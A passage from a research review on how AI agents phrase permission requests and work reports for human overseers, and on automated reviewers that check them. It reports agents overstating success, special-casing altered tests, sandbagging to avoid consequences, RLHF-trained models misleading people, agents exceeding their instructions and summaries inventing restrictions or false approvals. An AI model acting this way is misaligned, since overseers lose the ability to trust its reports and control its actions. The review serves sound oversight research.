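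The ticks may partly explain this. Each requirement on the new display had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers added these marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants who relied on the tick were therefore relying on the agent they were supposed to check. In the auditor example, "Summary totals only" would get a green tick if the agent believed, or had written, that the attachment contained nothing else.

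One participant complained that the tick made the system seem "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks raised confidence, but they didn't test the display without ticks. The links and highlights could also have led people to overestimate how much they had checked. Many participants checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

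The consequence screen had the opposite effect on confidence. People who used it were modestly better at judging when they were right than people who used the log. Like the Microsoft display, it added a short, prominent summary to a longer record. But it took its facts from recorded events, all of them true in the experiment, and left the overseer to decide whether the action broke the rule. The Microsoft display gave a verdict on each requirement, and some were false. This would explain the different results, although the tasks and participants differed too.

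### Describing a risk or recommending a decision

An older experiment compared AI advice given as a description with AI advice given as a recommendation. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might become violent.

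Some participants got no advice. Others saw the output of a language model, worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The researchers had trained a biased version of the model, which suggested calling the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. They used GPT-2, a very old model now, but how people react to biased advice doesn't depend on which model produces it.

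The table shows how strongly a suggestion to call the police affected people's decisions. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect, and higher ratios mean people tended to follow it.

| Participants and model | Instruction (95% confidence interval) | Description (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |
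| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |

People who received biased instructions became more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, while people who received biased descriptions or no advice did not. Medical training did little to reduce the effect of the instructions.

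Describing the risk also made good advice less influential. People without medical training showed no clear response to a flag from either model, so the wording can't have helped them tell good advice from bad. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. The experiment measured bias but didn't score whether each decision was right.

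The instruction and the flag differed in more than wording. The instruction told participants what to do on every call, whereas the flag appeared only when the model detected a risk of violence. A missing flag is much easier to overlook than an instruction to send medical help.

A description can also steer people through what it leaves out. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that descriptive systems don't provide neutral information, because they can favour some goals and values over others. The crisis-line flag, for example, warned of violence by the caller but not of the danger the police might pose to him. Similarly, an agent's request could describe a payment accurately but mention only its benefits.

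More recent evidence from agents shows that neutral descriptions are not enough to make people refuse actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in the same plain language and made no recommendation.

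One group decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. For another group, an automated reviewer approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

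| Group | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions approved when prompted | Excessive actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 40% |
| Automated reviewer first | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 46% |
| Own rules first | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 60% |

People who read the same descriptions approved 40% of the excessive actions in one group and 67% in another. People who had chosen "never" didn't see the relevant prompts, so the 67% leaves out some of the most cautious participants. But that can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of the excessive actions went ahead even when those blocked by the rules are included in the total. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

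Most people used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually approved the action when asked. Perhaps they felt that setting rules had already protected them, although the experiment didn't test this. Fewer prompts didn't guarantee more careful decisions. In the group with the automated reviewer, seven of the ten prompts concerned an excessive action, yet people in that group approved such actions slightly more often than people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

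Some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, so their approval rates are less alarming than the same rates would be for leaking confidential invoices. For example, at least 84% of people in each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But depending on the group, 35% to 59% of the people prompted about permanently deleting an old work timesheet also allowed it, although nobody had asked the assistant to delete it.

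### What developers review, by their own account

Experiments make people pay attention to requests that they might skim at work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use AI coding agents about what they normally do. It asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets.

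Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not significant. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer also checks what the agent does while writing the code. Code review can miss an action, such as copying a password to another server, that leaves no trace in the finished program.

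The 61% includes every developer with even one such habit, so it sounds worse than it is. The share for each kind of action ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can also be sensible. The answers depend on developers' memory and honesty, and the survey didn't ask which actions they had approved in advance through their settings.

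Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

One finding hints that the format of a request matters. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review. A diff gives the reader something exact to check, and a permission prompt could similarly show which files a command will change. But people who read diffs may just be more careful in general. The researchers hypothesize that previews of an action's effects improve decisions, but leave this for others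 to test.

Reports of accidents suggest that such previews are often missing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" is short and easy to read, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no prompt could have helped. As with the safety reports from Pennsylvania, we can't use these numbers to estimate how often unclear prompts cause accidents.

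### What users of Claude Code approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that people approve carelessly, because if 3% of requests deserved refusal, an overseer who refused exactly those would also approve 97%.

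Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. We can't tell from these records how much of the difference is due to the form of the request. A plan usually contains more explanation than a prompt to run one command, and people may read prose more critically. But a plan also arrives before the work begins, covers many decisions at once, and gives users more to disagree with. Someone may reject a plan because they want one step changed, while a request to list the files in a folder offers no such choice.

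A test with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence about attention, because the right answer was known. The testers worked on a coding task without knowing which part of their behaviour the study was measuring. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

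That is an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%, far above the 55% for the short description in the four-screen experiment. At that rate, the overseer in the earlier calculation would approve 17 of the 20 unsafe requests among the 1,000. The volunteers in the four-screen experiment knew that their job was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and met one dangerous command after many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use, though they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we have only one of the two rates needed to judge their accuracy.

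Like Codex, Claude Code has an automated reviewer that can replace the person. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so having both check every command would have stopped 943. Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default in its own product, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

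Neither the survey nor Anthropic's data isolates the effect of form. Wu and colleagues asked about habits without showing anyone a prompt, while Anthropic's testers all judged ordinary permission prompts. A better prompt might have raised the 13.6% considerably, or people might have clicked past it just as quickly.

Many users also stop receiving prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to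 watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but watching only protects users from actions they can notice in time or undo.

Anthropic's published work compares forms of input only for the automated reviewer. This reviewer reads the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's prose or the results that tools returned. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". When engineers restored the prose and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. When the reviewer saw only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

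A request consisting of the user's own words and the exact action therefore worked better than a shorter or longer one. Both also helped the volunteers judge the invoice request, though a language model may respond differently from a person. Because the engineers removed the prose and the tool results together, we can't tell which had made the reviewer's decisions worse. The finished reviewer still missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes.

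## Tests of the models that write the requests

Anthropic's engineers could hide the agent's prose from their automated reviewer, but a person who wants to know why an agent needs to send a file usually has to rely on the agent's explanation. Unless software assembles the request from recorded events, the request can be no better than what the model puts in it. The model has to notice that it should ask, keep track of what the user has allowed, and describe its work truthfully in whatever form the designer chose.

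### Asking for the right thing at the right time

In DelegationBench, ten models judged proposed actions by choosing from the same four options as the human annotators: act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse. Pochampally found that in 12 scenarios where a fact was plainly missing, the models requested it in all 600 trials.

The models were less reliable about permission. Depending on the model, they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where most annotators would have stopped. They could also be stricter than people. In one pair of scenarios, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m. The user asked for that change in one version, but only asked the agent to look for conflicts in the other. Across 12 such pairs, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't requested the action, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81%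 to 53%.

All of these figures come from models judging an action that somebody else proposed. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask less often:

| Model | Asked when judging a proposed action | Asked when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
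| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The two settings differed in several ways. When doing the task, the model had to work out the action for itself, and its instructions didn't mention permission. The experiment can't show which difference mattered, and newer models may behave differently, but a better request form can't help an overseer if the agent never sends a request.

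Clear rules help much more. When a written policy settled whether the agent needed approval, three of the models decided correctly at least 97% of the time. An agent is therefore much more likely to ask at the right moment if the user says "summary totals only" than if it has to guess.

Pochampally wrote a three-line rule to show that a high agreement score doesn't prove that a model responds to what matters. The rule, written after seeing the scenarios, checked for risky words. It matched the annotators' decisions on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature.

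Strict matching, by contrast, made models look worse than they were. Software that required every detail of a tool call to match the intended one accepted 59% of calls. Two reviewers who didn't know the software's verdicts judged that about 95% did what was intended. Most mismatches were differences in formatting. Software that checks an agent's entries against a file or a record could produce false alarms in the same way.

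Questions that combine two purposes are also hard to score. In a separate test, some tasks lacked both permission and a necessary fact. The scoring software classed 51 replies as asking only for permission, but all 51 named the missing fact inside the question. Depending on how those replies are counted, the models were right from 30% to 100% of the time. Such questions are also hard for overseers, because a plain "yes" often doesn't fully answer them. A form with separate fields for the permission and the fact would avoid this.

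Models did follow more specific replies. In a small test on sending messages, the reply approved a modified version of the action. Four of the five model families carried out exactly that version in all 15 trials, and the fifth did so in 13. No model took a forbidden action in 268 trials where the reply refused permission. It therefore looks worthwhile to give overseers a text box for answers such as "send the totals without the rows".

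### What gets into a summary

When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the agent summarizes it, discards most of the original and continues from the summary. If the summary misstates what the user allowed, every later request may be wrong too.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested this on invented office and coding tasks, each with a record of which actions needed approval. In one summary, an agent listed "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki" among its next steps, although it could publish there without approval. The agent that continued from this summary asked for approval in all four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler, the agent asked in one run.

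Invented restrictions and false approvals were uncommon. In tasks that Chu hadn't used to develop the test, between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries from two small models contained a restriction that nobody had imposed, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false approval. For three much larger models, 0.3% to 1.7% of summaries contained an invented restriction.

An invented restriction leads the agent to interrupt the overseer unnecessarily, but a false approval is more dangerous because the agent may act without sending any request. In some cases a manager had approved an action and later withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. In two sets of replays, agents given summaries with false approvals took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. That fell to 7 of 120 when Chu replaced the false sentences, and to none when the agents had the full history. In a later set,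 the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48.

Deleting an invented restriction was a less reliable remedy. It sharply reduced needless requests in the tasks Chu used to develop the test, but had no significant effect in the main planned test on new tasks, where 126 of 148 runs contained a request before the deletion and 119 did after. Many of the restrictions in the new tasks arose after the system rejected the agent's request to publish to the wrong place, and the rejection was then misreported in the summary as a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the agent without the name of the right place. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, including that name, only 43 of 148 runs contained a request.

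Most of the restrictions in the development tasks seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent had already reasoned that the action might need approval. The instructions did include the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval.

| Episodes in which the agent asked about | Old sentence | New sentence |
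|---|---|---|
| An allowed action, development tasks | 278 of 1,920 | 112 of 1,920 |
| An action that needed approval, development tasks | 1,030 of 1,920 | 1,015 of 1,920 |
| An allowed action, new tasks | 485 of 3,840 | 178 of 3,840 |
| An action that needed approval, new tasks | 2,205 of 3,840 | 2,199 of 3,840 |

The new sentence removed about 60% of the needless requests and almost none of the necessary ones. Few changes to a request form could save an overseer as much time. However, the new sentence applied throughout the task, so it may have prevented many of these requests before the agent wrote any summary. It is also safe only if the rules list every action that needs approval.

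Chu also varied the form of the summary itself. One version required headings, including "Approvals", under which the agent had to record what it had requested and the exact answer. Another asked only for a short note.

| Summaries with an invented restriction | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | about 7.4% | about 3.9% |
| Fixed headings | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Short note | 4.3% | 2.2% |

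The headings did no better overall than the short note. Each figure in the last two rows is based on about 230 summaries, so the test could have missed a modest difference. But a heading can't correct an agent's misunderstanding of the facts, and an agent that wrongly believes it needs approval can say so under "Approvals" as easily as anywhere else.

In this study, two copies of a Claude model labelled the summaries, reading only those that a simpler program had flagged. Chu checked 60 of their labels and agreed with 78%, and a second person read 30 of the same summaries. Both found more unsupported statements than the models did, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

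### False reports of success

Coding agents often end a task with a report of what they did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 of these reports from real programming sessions with the recorded work. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

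A long report with one unsupported sentence counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, so the 37% doesn't mean that over a third of the work failed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success, a pattern that matters to an overseer. In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back. The user had to complain before the agent discovered that its routine discarded every instruction for creating a table.

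A required field reading "Problem fixed: yes" would have been just as wrong as the agent's sentence. The agent would have been more likely to notice the problem if it had been required to enter the command it used to check the fix and that command's output.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested how well coding agents build other agents and compared their final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. Four of the nine said that code worked or had passed a check when its final version had never run. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. An overseer with little time should therefore check claims of success first, although 21 reports are too few to rule out an occasional false admission.

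Agents can be more candid when someone asks them directly. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks with an altered test that no honest solution could pass. In 55 runs, a model passed by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Two of the models accounted for 52 of those runs and at first mentioned the trick in none of them, mostly because they wrote no visible text. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know, all 55 reports disclosed the trick.

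The open question was enough to get the models to reveal the trick, without a field labelled "Did you cheat?". But the models had already passed the test and had nothing to gain from hiding the trick. An agent asking for permission may be refused if it reveals the same sort of fact, so it has more reason to hide it.

An earlier pilot by Ghosh shows why a status field needs a written report beside it. A small model had to submit its work as "done" or "not done" and add a report. In 36 runs on impossible tasks, it chose "done" 13 times. Each time it disclosed the failing or altered test in its report, but anyone who saw only the status would have been misled. In some reports, though, the model used a euphemism, saying it had "fixed a typo" in a test it had rewritten. When the instructions told it not to edit tests and to say so if the tests couldn't all pass, it chose "not done" in all 12 runs.

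The 55 candid reports are compatible with the 37% of reports that contain unsupported claims. A model can easily describe a trick it has just written into its code, but it is harder to tell whether a repair works, and the agent may not have checked. Many false entries are therefore errors, which a designer can reduce by making the agent check before it writes.

### Training a model to confess

A model may also learn to fill in the form with whatever earns a good score. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a grader, often another model, rates highly. If the grader can't tell a true entry from a false one that looks right, training can favour the false one. Clinicians do something similar when they choose override reasons because they look good.

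OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive. After a model answers a user, it receives a system message requesting a report with fixed parts. The model lists every instruction and constraint that its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and lists anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the report only for accuracy and completeness. An admission in the report can't lower the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats can admit it and still keep both rewards.

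OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be one in ten if the model broke them in 44% of cases, and four in ten if it broke them in 11%. Most of the failures to confess involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

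One experiment tested the idea with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader accepted these labels more often as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, and by the end of training they reported nearly every failure.

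*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a calculation. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, it earns more reward on average by cheating. In the confession, a lie may still fool the grader half the time, but a model that cheated earns more by admitting it, because it can point to the evidence and even an imperfect grader will accept the admission more than half the time.

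This reasoning is harder to apply to a permission request. A confession comes after the answer and can't affect the answer's reward, but the overseer may refuse a request that includes "the file contains invoice rows". If the agent's training rewards finished tasks, the agent again has an incentive not to mention the rows. The method is better suited to reports on completed work.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the training, when the model had behaved badly, it was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it wasn't sure. It may have become more honest, or only more thorough. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already reported this correctly most of the time.

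Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model could avoid a threatened consequence by deliberately answering questions badly. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them. The model sometimes mentioned bad behaviour under "uncertainties" without marking any instruction as broken, so a reader checking only the ticks and crosses would have missed it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the confession's rigid structure may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

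A small, informal reproduction by Abhishu suggests that many false confessions are errors. When Abhishu told several untrained models to number every word before reporting on the same word-counting task, most of the false confessions disappeared. A trained model with eight billion parameters remained honest under several kinds of pressure to appear compliant, but its honesty rate fell to about 3% under instructions written to break its safeguards. An attacker might achieve the same effect by planting instructions in a vendor's note.

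Li (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, reports that models trained to admit simple factual errors also revealed hidden objectives when questioned. Their answers scored 0.98 for identifying these objectives, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The original model lied and scored 0. This training presumably needs examples in which the model would otherwise have lied, since it can't correct dishonesty that doesn't occur.

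Other training has made self-reports worse. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learns to predict what an agent's tools will return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. In a separate case, an assistant learned to end its answers by declaring them helpful or perfect. Both graders needed evidence that the model could not have written itself.

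A checklist can still help the reviewer. Yang and colleagues built an automated reviewer that looked for the kinds of false claim they had found in earlier reports, and compared it with the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Both could read the record of the work. The guided reviewer scored 93%, about 13 points higher than the other. Nobody has tested whether the list would help a human overseer as much.

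### Fields for confidence and risk

A form might ask how sure the agent is that an action is safe. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two model families 100 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer as a number. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher rating about 95% of the time. The ratings distinguished right from wrong answers much better than repeating each question and counting how often the answers agreed. The models gave some wrong answers every time the question was repeated.

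The exact confidence score was less dependable. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question asking for it, keeping the meaning the same, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a designer sends every request below 0.8 to an overseer, rewording the confidence field would somewhat change which requests are sent. Trivia is also easier to judge than the effect of a command. When the models wrote biographies, their confidence only modestly separated supported claims from contradicted ones.

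Models are much worse at predicting their own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' direct answers about how they would behave and what they did. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them which of two situations would be more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak. A field such as "Likelihood that I will exceed my instructions: low" would therefore give an overseer almost no information, even if the model weren't trying to mislead anyone.

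### Whether the format changes the answer

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a strict format such as JSON, which stores labelled fields as text. Accuracy fell most on tasks that take several steps, such as arithmetic problems, and rose on some classification tasks. One cause was the order of the fields. If the form puts "answer" before "reasoning", a model that reasons only in its written output has to give its answer before it has done any reasoning.

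The company .txt, which sells software for producing structured output, published a rebuttal the same year. The company argued that the prompts for the two formats hadn't been equivalent, and found that structured answers did at least as well when the prompts were equivalent. The problem has since become less important, because models that reason privately before answering can finish thinking before they fill in the first field.

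Pochampally's recent tests support this for clear decisions. Rewriting a policy from ordinary language into a structured version did not reliably improve accuracy, which was at least 97% with both. Whether the model asked questions through a special type of reply or through a tool also made no clear difference. However, these models were already close to perfect, so the tests couldn't have detected much benefit.

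Format mattered far more when the right decision was unclear. Pochampally gave each model the same 48 scenarios in five formats, including a menu, a policy-style version and an open question. Changing the format shifted the share of scenarios in which a model chose to act by up to 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for the small model GPT-OSS-20B. Varying the order of the menu options brought every model somewhat closer to the annotators' votes. Rewording a form may therefore change how often the agent asks, as well as what the overseer reads.

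The menu could also conceal what the model meant. Each model had to choose one of the four responses and give a reason in one sentence. Two other models then read the reasons from three of the models without seeing the choices. The reasons matched nearly all the choices to act or ask permission, but only 56% of the refusals. In 41 of 146 refusals, both readers thought the real objection was that the user hadn't given permission. An overseer who saw only the label would have thought that the agent considered the action improper, but one who also read the reason could have seen that the user's permission might be enough.

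### Writing that convinces people

Unlike these tests, two experiments from 2024 asked people to approve or refuse something based on what a model had written. Both used models that are now very old.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They also trained it to play a "sneaky" role, writing wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. As training went on, people with limited time judged the honest solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Training a model purely to get the right answer raised its accuracy about twice as much, but made its solutions harder to follow.

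In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to prefer. They then gave people a few minutes to judge each of the models' answers to programming problems and questions about a long text. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

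Nobody had told those models to deceive. They were rewarded for winning approval, and a persuasive wrong answer earned the same reward as a right one. If developers trained an agent on whether overseers approve its requests, the training would likewise reward persuasive wrong statements in every part of the form that the agent writes, including the fields. It would not affect fields that software fills in from the record.

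We don't know how often today's overseers would accept a false entry. The researchers who found unsupported claims in 37% of work reports had the full record and time to search it, while an overseer with a queue of requests has neither. Nobody has yet tested which errors people catch when they read these reports in structured form and in free text.
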